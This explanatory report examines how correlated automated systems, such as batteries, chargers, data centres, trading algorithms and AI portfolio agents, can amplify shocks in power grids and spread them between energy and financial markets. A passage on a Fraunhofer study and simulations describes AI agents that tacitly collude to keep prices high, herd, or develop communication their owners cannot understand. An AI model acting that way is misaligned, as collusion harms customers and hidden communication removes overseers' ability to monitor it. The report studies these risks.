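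ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, reports in its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) that automated trading has grown. On EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, automated systems executed 44% of traded volume in 2020 and 70% in 2024. It also reports that daily transactions across Europe's wholesale power and gas markets rose from one million in 2015 to more than 30 million in 2025. The number of orders per completed trade has also risen, steadily in intraday electricity and much faster in the main Dutch gas contract.

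Like the figures for shares and oil, these cover automation of every kind. The EPEX share also covers only intraday trading, which made up 1.6% of the electricity volume that ACER recorded on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. Contracts for later delivery made up 92%. Intraday trading matters more than its size suggests, because companies use it to make their last corrections before the grid operator takes over.

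ACER's register does not reliably show which firms use algorithms. Firms must now declare algorithmic trading, but only 671 of 21,169 registered participants had done so, which ACER finds hard to reconcile with what its market analysts observe. In August, ACER (2026) reported that it was adapting its surveillance to the growth of algorithmic trading.

Some testimony suggests that algorithms move power prices without a reason in supply or demand. European exchanges briefly stop cross-border intraday trading three times a day to prepare for auctions. Frank Boerman-Lima, a TenneT specialist in cross-border capacity, told Montel that bots push Dutch and German prices apart during these pauses and that the gap collapses in a burst of trading when the pause ends. Differences in supply and demand between the two countries can also separate prices during a pause, so order records would be needed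 to show how much of the gap the bots create.

Traders can also use algorithms to disrupt a market deliberately. In 2024 the Spanish regulator penalised three companies whose bots had flooded the intraday market with orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. ACER explains that the companies aimed to slow the exchange's computers so that their real orders would be first in the queue when capacity to France became available. The decisions were open to appeal.

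### When equipment acts together

Correlated trading and correlated operation affect a grid differently. Suppose the software of a thousand battery owners buys power at 15:00 for delivery at 18:00. The price rises, and a gas-fired power station sells to them and prepares to run. The batteries have not yet drawn any power, and every purchase has a seller who must deliver. If the same batteries start charging at 18:00 without having bought power, no seller has to agree first. The demand arrives all at once, and the grid operator has to find the supply.

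In the share-market examples, a falling price triggered sales that lowered it further. Equipment that responds to power prices normally counteracts price moves, because batteries discharge when power is expensive and charge when it is cheap. This steadies the grid unless the combined response is larger than the imbalance it is correcting.

In a hypothetical example, a grid is 100 MW short of supply. Its batteries discharge at full power whenever the latest published price is high and charge at full power whenever it is low.

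| | With 60 MW of batteries | With 300 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 MW short | 100 MW short |
| After the high price appears | 40 MW short | 200 MW surplus |
| After the next price appears | 40 MW short | 400 MW short |
| After the one after that | 40 MW short | 200 MW surplus |

The smaller group removes most of the shortage, while the larger one turns it into a surplus and then into a shortage four times as large as the original. If the grid spends equal time in surplus and in shortage, the average with 300 MW of batteries is a shortage of 100 MW, the same as at the start. Bills based on quarter-hour averages would not reflect the swings.

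If solar plants all switch off when the price goes negative, they can turn a surplus of electricity into a shortage. Heat pumps that pause together during an expensive half-hour may also restart together, because the houses have all been cooling in the meantime.

### A condition for stable prices

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) derives a condition under which such swings die out. In its model, the grid operator does not know how much customers value electricity, so it assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet that demand. Customers adjust their use in response, and the operator bases the next price on how much they used.

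The result depends on *price elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. Let d be the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign, and s that of supply. If the price is x% above its stable level, customers use about d·x% less. The operator then needs that much less supply, and the price that brings it forth is (d/s)·x% below the stable level. For small changes:

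Next deviation = −(d/s) × current deviation

Prices settle if demand responds less strongly than supply at every price. When d/s, the ratio of demand's response to supply's, is 0.5, a price that starts 4% too high is then 2% too low, 1% too high and 0.5% too low. When d/s is 1.5, it goes from 4% too high to 6% too low, 9% too high and 13.5% too low.

This condition is sufficient for stability, but a market that violates it at some prices may still be stable. The simple version also depends on the crude forecast, since an operator that anticipated customers' reactions would not repeat the same mistake every period. The model also leaves out congested power lines and limits on generators' output. Every battery and smart charger added to a grid raises the elasticity of demand, so Roozbehani and colleagues expected such equipment to make prices more volatile if customers paid the wholesale price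 directly and nothing else changed.

### How many batteries are too many

Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) quantified herd behaviour on the Belgian grid in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*. They replayed the grid's minute-by-minute imbalances from 2023 and added simulated batteries that responded to the published imbalance price, which reaches the market about two minutes late. Each battery discharged above one price and charged below another. Batteries with cautious owners required a higher price to discharge and a lower price to charge than those with bold owners.

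Adding 200 MW of batteries cut the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5%. Larger additions saved less, and from 450 MW the cost was higher than with no added batteries, because the operator had to pay for reserves to correct the overshoots. Minute-by-minute imbalances grew, but the quarter-hour averages hardly changed, as in the 300 MW example.

The batteries still made money at 450 MW, so their owners had no financial reason to stop. Similarly, each hiring firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model did better with the shared algorithm while the group did worse. But the batteries' profit per megawatt fell as more were added, which would discourage some new investment. Once the total reached 100 MW, the most cautious owners earned more per megawatt than those with moderate thresholds, perhaps because they acted only when the grid was far enough out of balance to need their help.

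Changing the price formula made some difference. Under Belgium's current formula, a small amount of very expensive reserve can set the price for everyone. A formula that averages across reserves gave weaker price signals, and it produced the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards.

The figures of 200 and 450 MW are specific to this simulation. It leaves out reserves shared with other countries, and the 2023 imbalances already include the reactions of whoever was following the price at the time. The simulated batteries also don't adapt their strategy, whereas a real owner would soon notice that the price often reverses just after the battery responds. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators encourage controls that account for their own effect on the market and for other participants' reactions, and machine learning could help with both. Julien Jomaux, an energy consultant interviewed by Montel,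 expects the growing number of batteries to calm balancing prices eventually. His view is consistent with the simulation's results for the first 200 MW, and could hold for larger amounts if the controls improve.

### The Dutch balance signal

Swings of this kind have happened on the real Dutch grid. TenneT publishes the state of the system every minute, and its *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022) records that publication became faster in March of that year. Three years later, Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, told ACM that fast equipment was responding to the published signal more quickly than TenneT's reserves could adjust, so surpluses kept turning into shortages and back again.

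On one morning, the Dutch national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1,000 MW between 8:00 and 10:00. Measurements show that four large grid users switched on and off very quickly during those two hours. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, considers the weather an unlikely explanation because the four acted at the same time. The average gap between the one-minute and the quarter-hour imbalance grew from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. Some of that increase may be seasonal, since solar plants produce far more in summer. The association says the swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid.

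On 3 December 2024 TenneT began sending the signal to the market after five minutes instead of two, to discourage reactions. The longer delay could also have made the reactions worse, because equipment that acts on older information is more likely to push in the wrong direction. Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells forecasting to energy firms, reports that the change made no difference to how often TenneT had to correct in both directions within one quarter-hour. However, the Netherlands also joined a European platform for sharing reserves during this period, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay. TenneT later reversed the change and began to adjust the software that dispatches its reserves.

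The grid operators also proposed that equipment responding to the signal should change its output by at most 20% of its capacity a minute, or 100 MW a minute for units above 500 MW. A 50 MW battery would then take five minutes to go from idle to full power. Associations of energy and storage companies objected that passive balancing had helped the Dutch grid for years, and that the limit would make fast equipment behave like a gas-fired power station. Netbeheer Nederland agrees that passive balancing is beneficial. It therefore rejected the option of no longer publishing the signal, which would have required TenneT to buy far more reserves.

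The proposal describes fast equipment reacting to one public signal, which takes only a price threshold in a few lines of code. It gives no sign that AI is involved. Operators may now be turning to AI, because simple rules have become less profitable. Spectral calculates that even with perfect forecasts, the money a solar plant could earn by switching off at the right moments fell by 53–71% in a year, and says fixed rules sometimes lost money. The company recommends better forecasting models. Such models might predict the reversals and keep plants from reacting, but if many plants rented the same model, they could all hold back or switch off in the same minute.

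### Half a million car chargers

A clock can synchronise equipment, just as a price can. Many electricity suppliers offer a cheap night rate that starts at a fixed time. If 500,000 cars with 7-kilowatt chargers all start charging at that moment, demand jumps by 3,500 MW.

How quickly the frequency starts to fall depends on the size of the shortage, P, and on the energy stored in spinning machines, E:

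Initial fall in Hz per second = 50 × P / (2 × E)

On a grid with 150,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, a shortage of 3,500 MW lowers the frequency by 0.58 Hz in the first second. In Britain, automatic systems start cutting off customers at 48.8 Hz, and the frequency would fall that far in about two seconds if nothing else responded. Batteries and other fast reserves would respond within that time, but few operators hold enough to replace 3,500 MW.

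If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, an average of 833 chargers start every second, adding about 5.8 MW. Because the delays are independent, the increase is within 0.2 MW of that figure in most seconds. Demand still rises by 350 MW a minute, but power stations can follow such a rise, especially one that comes at the same time every night.

In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their rate. Chargers must also allow the maximum to be raised to 30 minutes, which would slow the increase in the example to about 2 MW a second. Drivers can override the delay.

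The remedy works even if every charger runs identical software, because owners who make the same decision no longer make it in the same second. But the cars still draw the full 3,500 MW after ten minutes, and if the grid cannot supply that much, some will have to charge later in the night.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. The day was sunny and wholesale prices were close to zero, so some people suggested that solar plants reacting to prices had caused the blackout.

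ENTSO-E's expert panel found a combination of causes: unstable voltage that morning, two periods of oscillation on the grid, inadequate voltage control by power stations and grid equipment, and rapid reductions in generators' output. Low prices can cause such reductions, because a plant has good reason to stop generating if it would have to pay to deliver its power.

A sudden drop in solar output can raise the grid's voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy, in fixed proportion to their output. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Power lines also raise the voltage when they carry less electricity. Plants that cut output at the same time in response to the same price would therefore have raised the voltage further, even if the grid had enough energy.

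The collapse itself had a different mechanism. From 12:32:57, generators in several Spanish provinces disconnected, and the grid lost roughly 2,000 MW of generation within about 20 seconds. High voltage appears to have triggered protective equipment at many of these sites. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect until the grid failed. The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to.

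Price-driven reductions were therefore at most one contributor to the conditions before the blackout. Protection settings and poor voltage control explain the collapse much better, and neither inquiry blamed AI. The cascade was still correlated behaviour, because many plants responded in the same way to rising voltage and each response raised the voltage further for the rest.

### Data centres that left together in Virginia

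At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a device that protects power lines from lightning failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore service, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. A group of large data centres then disconnected at the same time, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

According to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, the data centres' own systems had switched them to backup power. Batteries in these systems can cover a single voltage dip. But some of the systems also count dips, and after three within a minute they switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. This was a sensible way for each site to protect its computers, but because many sites had similar settings, they disconnected from the grid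 together.

The loss of demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz in North America, and also raised the voltage. Operators brought both under control without a blackout. Protection settings triggered the loss of demand, regardless of what the computers were running, and prices played no part. A larger group of data centres with the same settings could cause a more serious disturbance. AI's only connection with the event is that demand for it is making such groups larger.

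The firms' backup power supplies contained similar counters, so using different AI models would not have prevented this. In the same way, funds with unrelated forecasts can share a rule for measuring risk.

### A scenario with AI at every level

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical grid in which AI agents run household appliances, combine thousands of homes into "virtual power plants", forecast demand for grid operators and trade across borders. The study examines how such agents might herd, collude or develop ways of communicating that their owners do not understand.

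In the herding scenario, an optimistic forecast of renewable output leads several trading bots to buy electricity. The price rises, other agents follow the trend, and news sites report the rise, which attracts more buyers. Prices stop reflecting actual supply and demand until a shock or profit-taking brings them down.

The first step is doubtful, because a forecast of plentiful wind and sun should normally make electricity cheaper and lead bots to sell. The bubble would also have little time to grow, whereas a share can stay overpriced for years. Trading in a contract for power at 18:00 has to end by then, and anyone who has bought more than they can use must accept the imbalance price. The scenario is more plausible for contracts that cover months or years, which traders can resell many times before delivery.

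Darius and colleagues present their work as exploratory and deliberately simplify it. The herding and collusion scenarios assume identical agents, so they cannot show how similar real agents would be. The evidence they cite for herding in energy markets comes from market participants during oil price swings and crises such as Covid-19, not from AI agents on a grid. They also acknowledge that real agents may have limits that make them stop buying.

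Their collusion scenario has somewhat more support. In it, several virtual power plants rent bidding software from the same vendor, and each program learns that its rivals will match a higher price. The learning systems that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated also learned, without any agreement, to compete less aggressively, though in a financial market. ACM is looking into whether algorithms could raise energy prices in this way. Such collusion would harm customers by keeping prices too high, but the grid could remain stable.

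## How shocks pass between energy and finance

When batteries overshoot, a grid operator can correct the error within minutes. A lasting jump in the price of gas or power is harder to contain, because it also affects banks and funds that own no energy equipment. Shocks can pass in either direction between energy and finance through four channels.

| Channel | From energy to finance | From finance to energy | Does it need correlated decision systems? |
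|---|---|---|---|
| Margin calls | A jump in power prices forces producers to borrow or sell assets | Losses on shares or bonds force funds out of oil and gas contracts | No, though similar responses make it worse |
| One risk rule for many assets | Volatile oil prices make a fund sell shares and bonds | Volatile share prices make it sell oil | Yes, because one fund is too small to matter |
| Inflation and interest rates | Expensive energy raises expected rates and lowers bond prices | Higher rates reduce demand for fuel | No |
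| Shared news | Systems in share and bond markets trade on an energy headline | Systems in energy markets trade on a financial headline | Only if the reaction is mistaken or excessive |

### A hedge that drains cash

Suppose a company with hydroelectric and nuclear plants sells futures on 10 million MWh of next year's power at €50 per MWh, which fixes its income at €500 million. If the futures price then rises to €250, the company loses €200 per MWh on those contracts, and the clearing house collects the full €2 billion in cash. This payment for a change in price is called *variation margin*.

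The company is no poorer, because the power it will generate is now worth €2.5 billion. When it sells that power at €250, it will recover the €2 billion and keep the €500 million it planned on. But the power may be a year from delivery, and the cash is due within a day. If a drought or a breakdown stops the plants before then, the company will have no power to sell and will not recover the €2 billion.

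The company's deposit with the clearing house, called *initial margin*, rises too. At 20% of the contracts' value, it was €100 million when the price was €50. At €250 the same rate requires €500 million, and if the clearing house doubles the rate because prices are swinging more, it requires €1 billion. Most companies reach the clearing house through a bank, which can ask for more. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Aspects of Commodities Markets* (2023) reports that some banks asked for 1.5 to 2 times the clearing house's requirement in March 2022. At 1.5 times, the deposit is €1.5 billion, and the company has had to find €3.4 billion since it signed the contracts.

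The clearing house applies one price to every contract, so when the price of power rises, everyone who has sold it owes money on the same day, even if their decisions were not correlated. The clearing house normally passes these payments, called variation margin, to the buyers. The cash therefore stays in the financial system, but the buyers have no particular reason to lend it to the sellers.

Correlation matters more in how the companies respond to margin calls. If many of them buy back their contracts to avoid further calls, they push the price up and increase the calls on those that still hold theirs. Something similar happened in London's nickel market in March 2022, when the price rose by more than 270% in three trading days. Some traders who had bet on a fall bought nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up further. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled some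 of the trades.

Clearing houses' software could also act alike, since it generally raises initial margin when volatility rises. *Margin dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets in 2022* (Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO, 2023) surveyed 12 clearing houses and found that their practices varied considerably. Many could limit sudden margin increases and override their models under stress.

### Europe's margin calls in 2022

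Russia's invasion of Ukraine put several European power producers in the position of the company in the example. *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the benchmark Dutch gas price reached €339 per MWh in late August 2022, 18 times its level at the start of 2021. Initial margin on commodity contracts roughly doubled between late 2021 and mid-2022. The Finnish producer Fortum (2022) needed about €5 billion of collateral for its Nordic power contracts at the prices of 26 August. Ten days later, prices had dropped and it needed €3.5 billion.

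The total for Europe's margin calls is much less certain. Bloomberg's *Energy Trade Risks Collapsing Over Margin Calls of $1.5 Trillion* reports an estimate of $1.5 trillion or more from the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The Financial Stability Board reports that variation margin at European clearing houses, for contracts of every kind, had peaked at about $70 billion early in the year. Margins rose further by late 2022, but probably not twentyfold. Inquirer Business' *Europe energy crisis may deepen with looming liquidity crunch* quotes a European Central Bank policymaker who expected losses of €25–30 billion at worst. That figure is lower than Equinor's partly because it covers losses rather than cash owed, and a company can owe €2 billion today and lose nothing in the end.

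Governments stepped in at the start of September. Mukherjee and Lehto reported for Reuters that Finland planned to offer €10 billion in support and Sweden 250 billion kronor, about $23 billion. Finland's economy minister said the situation had the ingredients of a "Lehman Brothers of energy industry". Switzerland gave the utility Axpo a credit line of up to 4 billion francs, according to S&P Global (2022). These figures are upper limits, and the Financial Stability Board found no information on how much energy firms drew from such schemes across the EU. The Swedish National Debt Office charged a market-based fee for each guarantee, which would have discouraged companies from taking one they did not need.

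Sweden's finance minister said the problem was still confined to energy producers but could lead to a financial crisis, BNN Bloomberg reported. Banks were the obvious route for the problem to spread. Their credit lines to euro-area power producers grew from about €3 billion to more than €6 billion between March and April 2022. Four banks handled about 85% of exchange-traded energy positions. Banks' loans to large commodity traders were modest, at between 2% and 6% of the banking sector's core capital in the euro area, Britain and the United States, although the five most exposed euro-area banks averaged 15%.

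The Financial Stability Board found that the crisis had a limited effect on the rest of the financial system in February and March 2022, and the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO saw no substantial pressure on banks and other key intermediaries as of May 2023. But most of the new bank credit for energy firms was in Germany, where the state guaranteed credit lines, and by September 2022 several governments had promised billions more. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what margin calls of this size would do without public support.

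The strain also changed the energy market. Some companies hedged less because hedging now tied up so much cash, which left them more exposed to the next price move. Others swapped their futures for private contracts with banks, which demanded less collateral. The banks took over the futures and the margin calls, so the risk that a company would run out of cash became a risk that it would fail to pay its bank.

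Not every energy company held a position like the one in the example. Furtuna and colleagues simulated further price rises. Power producers' derivatives would have gained value on average, while one in three power distributors would have faced cash outflows. The data did not cover the companies' physical power and fuel, so the researchers could not tell hedges from bets. None of these accounts attributes the strain to trading software.

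### One limit for oil, shares and bonds

A fund can carry a shock between markets even if it has plenty of cash. Suppose it holds oil, shares and bonds, and on a typical day each holding gains or loses $1 million, independently of the others. The fund's typical daily swing is the square root of 1² + 1² + 1², or $1.73 million, which is also the largest swing its risk limit allows. If oil becomes twice as volatile, the fund's swing rises to $2.45 million, above the limit.

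The fund could return to its limit by selling half its oil. But if its rule is to shrink the whole portfolio in proportion, as a simple form of volatility targeting does, it sells 29% of everything. Those sales push down share and bond prices even though nothing about the shares or bonds has changed.

A rise in correlation can have the same effect. If each holding still swings by $1 million but the correlation between every pair rises from 0 to 0.5, the total swing is again $2.45 million and the fund again sells 29% of everything. If many funds do this together, their sales make oil, shares and bonds fall at the same time. The funds' software then measures a higher correlation, which triggers more sales.

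This channel does need correlated decision systems, though a few lines of arithmetic would do.

### Index money and commodity prices

Commodity index investing is the best-studied case of one decision moving many markets. An index fund divides its money among commodities in fixed proportions. If oil makes up 40% of the index and cotton 2%, and an investor withdraws $100 million because shares have fallen, the fund sells $40 million of oil and $2 million of cotton, regardless of how the cotton harvest is going.

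Tang and Xiong, in *Index Investment and Financialization of Commodities*, found that American commodity futures became increasingly correlated with one another as index investment grew in the 2000s. The increase was significantly larger for commodities in the two most popular indices than for the rest. Commodity futures in China showed no such increase, which weakens the explanation that growing Chinese demand was raising all commodity prices together. Xiong's *The Financialization of Commodity Markets* (2014) dates the change to after 2004, when significant index money began to arrive, and notes that it intensified after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

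The comparison between indexed and other commodities is persuasive but not conclusive. Index providers choose large, heavily traded commodities, which may be the ones most exposed to the world economy. A global recession would then make their prices fall together even if no index fund existed. The stronger correlation after Lehman's failure fits that explanation as well as it fits Tang and Xiong's.

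*Speculators, Commodities and Cross-Market Linkages* (Büyükşahin and Robe, 2014) used regulators' records of traders' positions and found that commodities and shares moved together more when hedge funds were more active, especially funds that traded in both markets. It found no such link for index traders. *Convective Risk Flows in Commodity Futures Markets* (Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong, 2015) found that financial investors cut their commodity holdings during the 2008 crisis when expected share volatility rose, and that producers and other hedgers took the other side. This is good evidence that a shock can travel from finance to commodities, and it predates AI agents by many years.

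Index investment therefore probably linked commodity prices to one another to some extent. The link between commodities and shares seems to depend more on funds that can respond to losses in one market by selling in another. An AI agent that manages a mixed portfolio could do the same.

### From gas prices to bond prices

Energy also affects finance through the cost of living. When gas becomes more expensive, so does electricity in countries where gas-fired plants often set the price. Shin, Kyriakopoulou and Perers Cook (2026), in *From power plays to price pressures*, note that gas is still important in setting British wholesale power prices and that electricity has become a more important part of household spending. Higher bills raise inflation, which leads investors to expect the central bank to raise interest rates. Existing bonds then lose value because their payments are fixed.

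Suppose a bond's price falls by about 8% for every percentage point that its yield rises. A half-point rise then lowers the price by about 4%. An unhedged fund that has bought €100 million of these bonds with €5 million of its own money loses about €4 million, or four-fifths of its capital, and will probably have to sell bonds.

The bond price would fall even without correlated software, because investors who expect higher inflation want a higher yield. Correlated decisions matter for the forced sales that may follow, and they could push yields too far if many models make the same forecast of central bank policy.

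In the other direction, higher interest rates tend to hold down energy prices. They slow the economy, which reduces demand for fuel, and make it more expensive to keep fuel in storage. A trader who borrows to store a $100 barrel of oil for a year pays $3 in interest at a rate of 3% and $5 at 5%, so higher rates encourage owners to sell sooner. These effects take weeks or months, so they offer little help during a sudden price surge.

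### One headline in several markets

Shared news can pass a shock between energy and financial markets even when no investor owns assets in both and nobody faces a margin call. Suppose a news service reports an attack on a gas export terminal. One firm's system buys gas futures, another's sells shares in a fertiliser maker, which uses gas as a raw material, and a third's sells government bonds. If the report is true, all three trades may be sensible.

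If the report is false, the same error moves prices in all three markets, and each move may appear to confirm the others. The bond system might treat the jump in gas prices as evidence that the report is true, while the gas system treats the fall in bonds the same way. Prices in the three markets could then look like three independent sources, as X, CNBC and Reuters did during the false tariff headline of April 2025.

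This confirmation across markets is a conjecture, because the false-commentary test by Ross and colleagues used only one asset. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England lists more correlated behaviour as a risk if firms come to rely directly on AI for trading decisions, but gives no example of this happening. The Bank is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market in which central banks can watch language-model agents manage portfolios.

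### The energy shock of 2026

The Middle East conflict has strained all four channels since late February. Oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Prices fell after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, then rose again in the second half of the year.

The interest-rate channel worked much as expected. The Bank of England says British government bond yields have risen since July mainly because investors expect higher policy rates, which it attributes to energy prices and resilient growth. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise describes energy prices raising inflation and major central banks responding with tighter policy.

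Borrowed money amplified some of the moves. In spring 2026, hedge funds that had bet on lower interest rates cut their holdings of British, European and American government bonds. Their net sales of British bonds were about twice as large as the sales by pension funds and insurers that had overwhelmed the same market in autumn 2022, before the central bank intervened. But the 2026 sales were spread over a month rather than a week, which gave pension funds, insurers, asset managers and some other hedge funds time to buy. The two episodes illustrate why the speed of selling can matter more than the amount.

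Margin calls were also manageable. The Bank of England described those on energy traders as "material", without giving a figure, but the markets kept working. The Bank estimates that investment funds, pension funds and other non-banks had to pay about £0.4 billion on interest-rate contracts between 27 February and 9 March, compared with about £13 billion in the 2022 bond crisis.

In November the Bank of England reported some amplification within markets but limited spillovers across them. Hedge funds' sales had contributed to a rise in French bond yields, for example, but little of that stress reached British bonds.

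This is evidence against the idea that any large energy shock will now cascade through automated markets. It is much weaker evidence about AI agents, because few of them can have been placing orders. The central bank's published data don't separate sales decided by people from automated ones. Hedge funds were following similar strategies in several countries, but this correlation could come from people with the same training and lenders.

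Other factors also limited the shock. The ECB credits releases from oil reserves with steadying energy markets, and pension funds' bond strategies held more cash than in 2022. Enthusiasm about AI companies supported share prices, so AI did affect how markets responded, but as an investment. If that enthusiasm had faded in March, the same rise in oil prices might have led to much more selling.

### A gas headline traced to bonds and back

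The table traces how a shock could spread after a report of an attack on a gas terminal. A link is "documented" if it has been observed in a real market, "simulated" if it has appeared only in a model or experiment, and "conjectured" if it is plausible but untested.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The report raises the price of gas futures | Documented | Gas prices rose after attacks on energy infrastructure in 2026 |
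| AI agents misread the report alike and push the price too far | Simulated | The false-commentary test, in a market with one asset |
| Expensive gas raises the price of power | Documented | British wholesale prices |
| Power producers face margin calls and borrow from banks | Documented | Europe in 2022 |
| Investors expect higher interest rates, and bonds fall | Documented | Britain in 2026 |
| Hedge funds sell bonds and deepen the fall | Documented | Britain and France in 2026 |
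| AI agents at many funds sell bonds within the same minutes | Conjectured | No published trading records |
| Funds with losses on bonds close their gas positions | Conjectured | Investors left other commodities in 2008, but when share volatility rose |
| Energy firms hedge less, so the next headline moves gas further | Conjectured | Hedging fell and price impact rose in 2022, but nobody has shown that one caused the other |

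The feedback from bonds to gas may not enlarge the original shock. Funds that own gas contracts would have to sell them, which would lower the price. Only funds that have bet on cheaper gas would have to buy contracts, which would push the price up further.

Even then, the effect could be small, because every link passes on only part of the shock. If gas rises by 10%, and the resulting losses on bonds eventually force gas purchases that add another 0.5 percentage points, the feedback factor k is 0.05 and the total rise is about 10.5%. For the total to be double the original rise, k would have to be 0.5, with the first trip from gas to bonds and back adding 5 percentage points. Automatic selling within a single market can reach that level more easily.

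## Making decision systems less alike

Two funds can sell in the same hour because their models both predict a fall, or because their risk rules have the same settings. Switching one fund to a different model would help in the first case but might change nothing in the second. To test which kind of similarity does more damage, Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings.

### Twenty shares and thousands of AI advisers

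In the standard version, the agents' clients own 5% of the market. Each client has a long-term target for the percentage of their money held in shares, which falls between 30% and 90%. Each client also has an agent that runs on one of several companies' models. The agents work in four steps.

1. Each agent forms a view of every share. Views vary partly because clients differ and partly because models do, but about half of the models' contribution is common to all the companies. The agents also expect recent price moves to continue.
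2. It decides which shares to hold more or less of than usual. It updates this choice only when the client talks to it, and clients talk more after a big market move.
3. It checks risk every day. Half the agents follow a volatility target, and 30% halve their shareholdings once the portfolio has lost more than 15% from its peak.
4. It places any trades immediately.

The agents follow simple rules and are not language models. Kohli took the correlation between companies' models from Ross and colleagues, and used the share returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The simulation draws blocks of about 20 consecutive trading days from those returns, so turbulent days stay together as they do in real markets.

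The agents' orders then push prices away from this path:

Price impact = Y × daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders, in days of normal trading)

Y sets the strength of the impact and is normally 1. When daily volatility is 1%, one day's worth of unabsorbed sales lowers a price by 1%, and four days' worth lowers it by 2%. When volatility is 4%, the same sales lower it by 4% and 8%.

The simulation tracks how far the agents' orders have moved each price, so Kohli can measure their effect separately from other causes. The main loss measure, *extreme loss*, is the size of the fall in the share index caused by agents that is exceeded in only one five-day period in 100. It is zero without agents, however far shares fall for other reasons.

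### Shared opinions and shared rules

The extreme loss rose from 0.6% when the agents held 1% of the market to 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. Kohli also simulated older robo-advisers with identical views, which review each client once a month on staggered dates. The AI agents' extreme loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the robo-advisers, though with a wide margin of error. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a regulator monitoring only ordinary volatility would have missed the difference.

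At the present concentration of chatbot use, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent decision-makers. Among business customers, where three companies receive 88% of spending, the figure is 2.7. The extreme loss did not rise with concentration, although fewer independent views might be expected to cause more forced selling. Among agents with strong views, the loss was 2.1% when their views were fully independent and 1.4% when they all used one provider.

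The explanation is that an agent with a low opinion of one share usually sells it to buy another. Shared opinions therefore crowd agents into the same shares without much net selling of the market, whereas a volatility rule makes them sell everything. Under the square-root formula, crowded buying also leaves some shares with unabsorbed purchases, which offset part of the later forced sales. When Kohli made impact proportional to order size, the apparent benefit of concentration largely disappeared, but concentration still did not increase losses.

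In a further test with 240 randomly varied markets, an index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later extreme losses, while provider concentration explained none.

These results apply best to advisers who keep each client's portfolio close to a long-term target. A hedge fund's agent that can sell everything, or bet on a fall, could much more easily turn a shared opinion into market-wide selling. Kohli also assumes that agreement between models does not rise in a crisis.

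Qiu and Han suspect that similarity in how systems interpret the market may be more dangerous than similarity in their risk settings. In their account, agents that detect the same features follow the same trends, which makes prices move smoothly. Measured volatility falls, the agents' risk rules allow larger positions, and a shock then forces the agents to cut their positions at the same time.

Another of their planned experiments would compare eight types of market, with similar or varied features, attitudes to risk and learning speeds. All its agents measure volatility with the same formula, so the experiment could not show how much varying that formula would help. The two accounts are also compatible, because shared opinions could lead systems to buy the same shares during a calm period, and shared rules could then lead them to sell those shares in a crisis.

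Data from live agents could help settle the matter, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to such agents.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that did not

Kohli compared each remedy with the standard market using the same returns, clients and views. The last column shows the change in clients' average yearly return after adjusting for risk and trading costs.

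| Change | Extreme loss | Client return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personal views | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Varied settings in risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
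| Slower trades, cap and varied settings together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Giving funds different volatility limits can reduce how much they sell at once. If three funds of $100 million each aim for daily volatility of no more than 1%, and measured volatility rises from 1% to 1.22%, each sells $18 million of shares, or $54 million in all. If their limits are instead 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%, the strictest fund already holds only $70 million of shares and sells $13 million. The middle fund sells $18 million and the least strict sells nothing, for a total of $31 million. The third fund would sell later, if volatility rose above 1.3%.

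The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying their settings cut the extreme loss by 65%. Slower trading cut it by only 19%, because it does not change the volatility that everyone measures. When every agent used a loss limit, slower trading cut the extreme loss by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. A loss limit triggers one large sale, and spreading that sale out gives buyers time to arrive.

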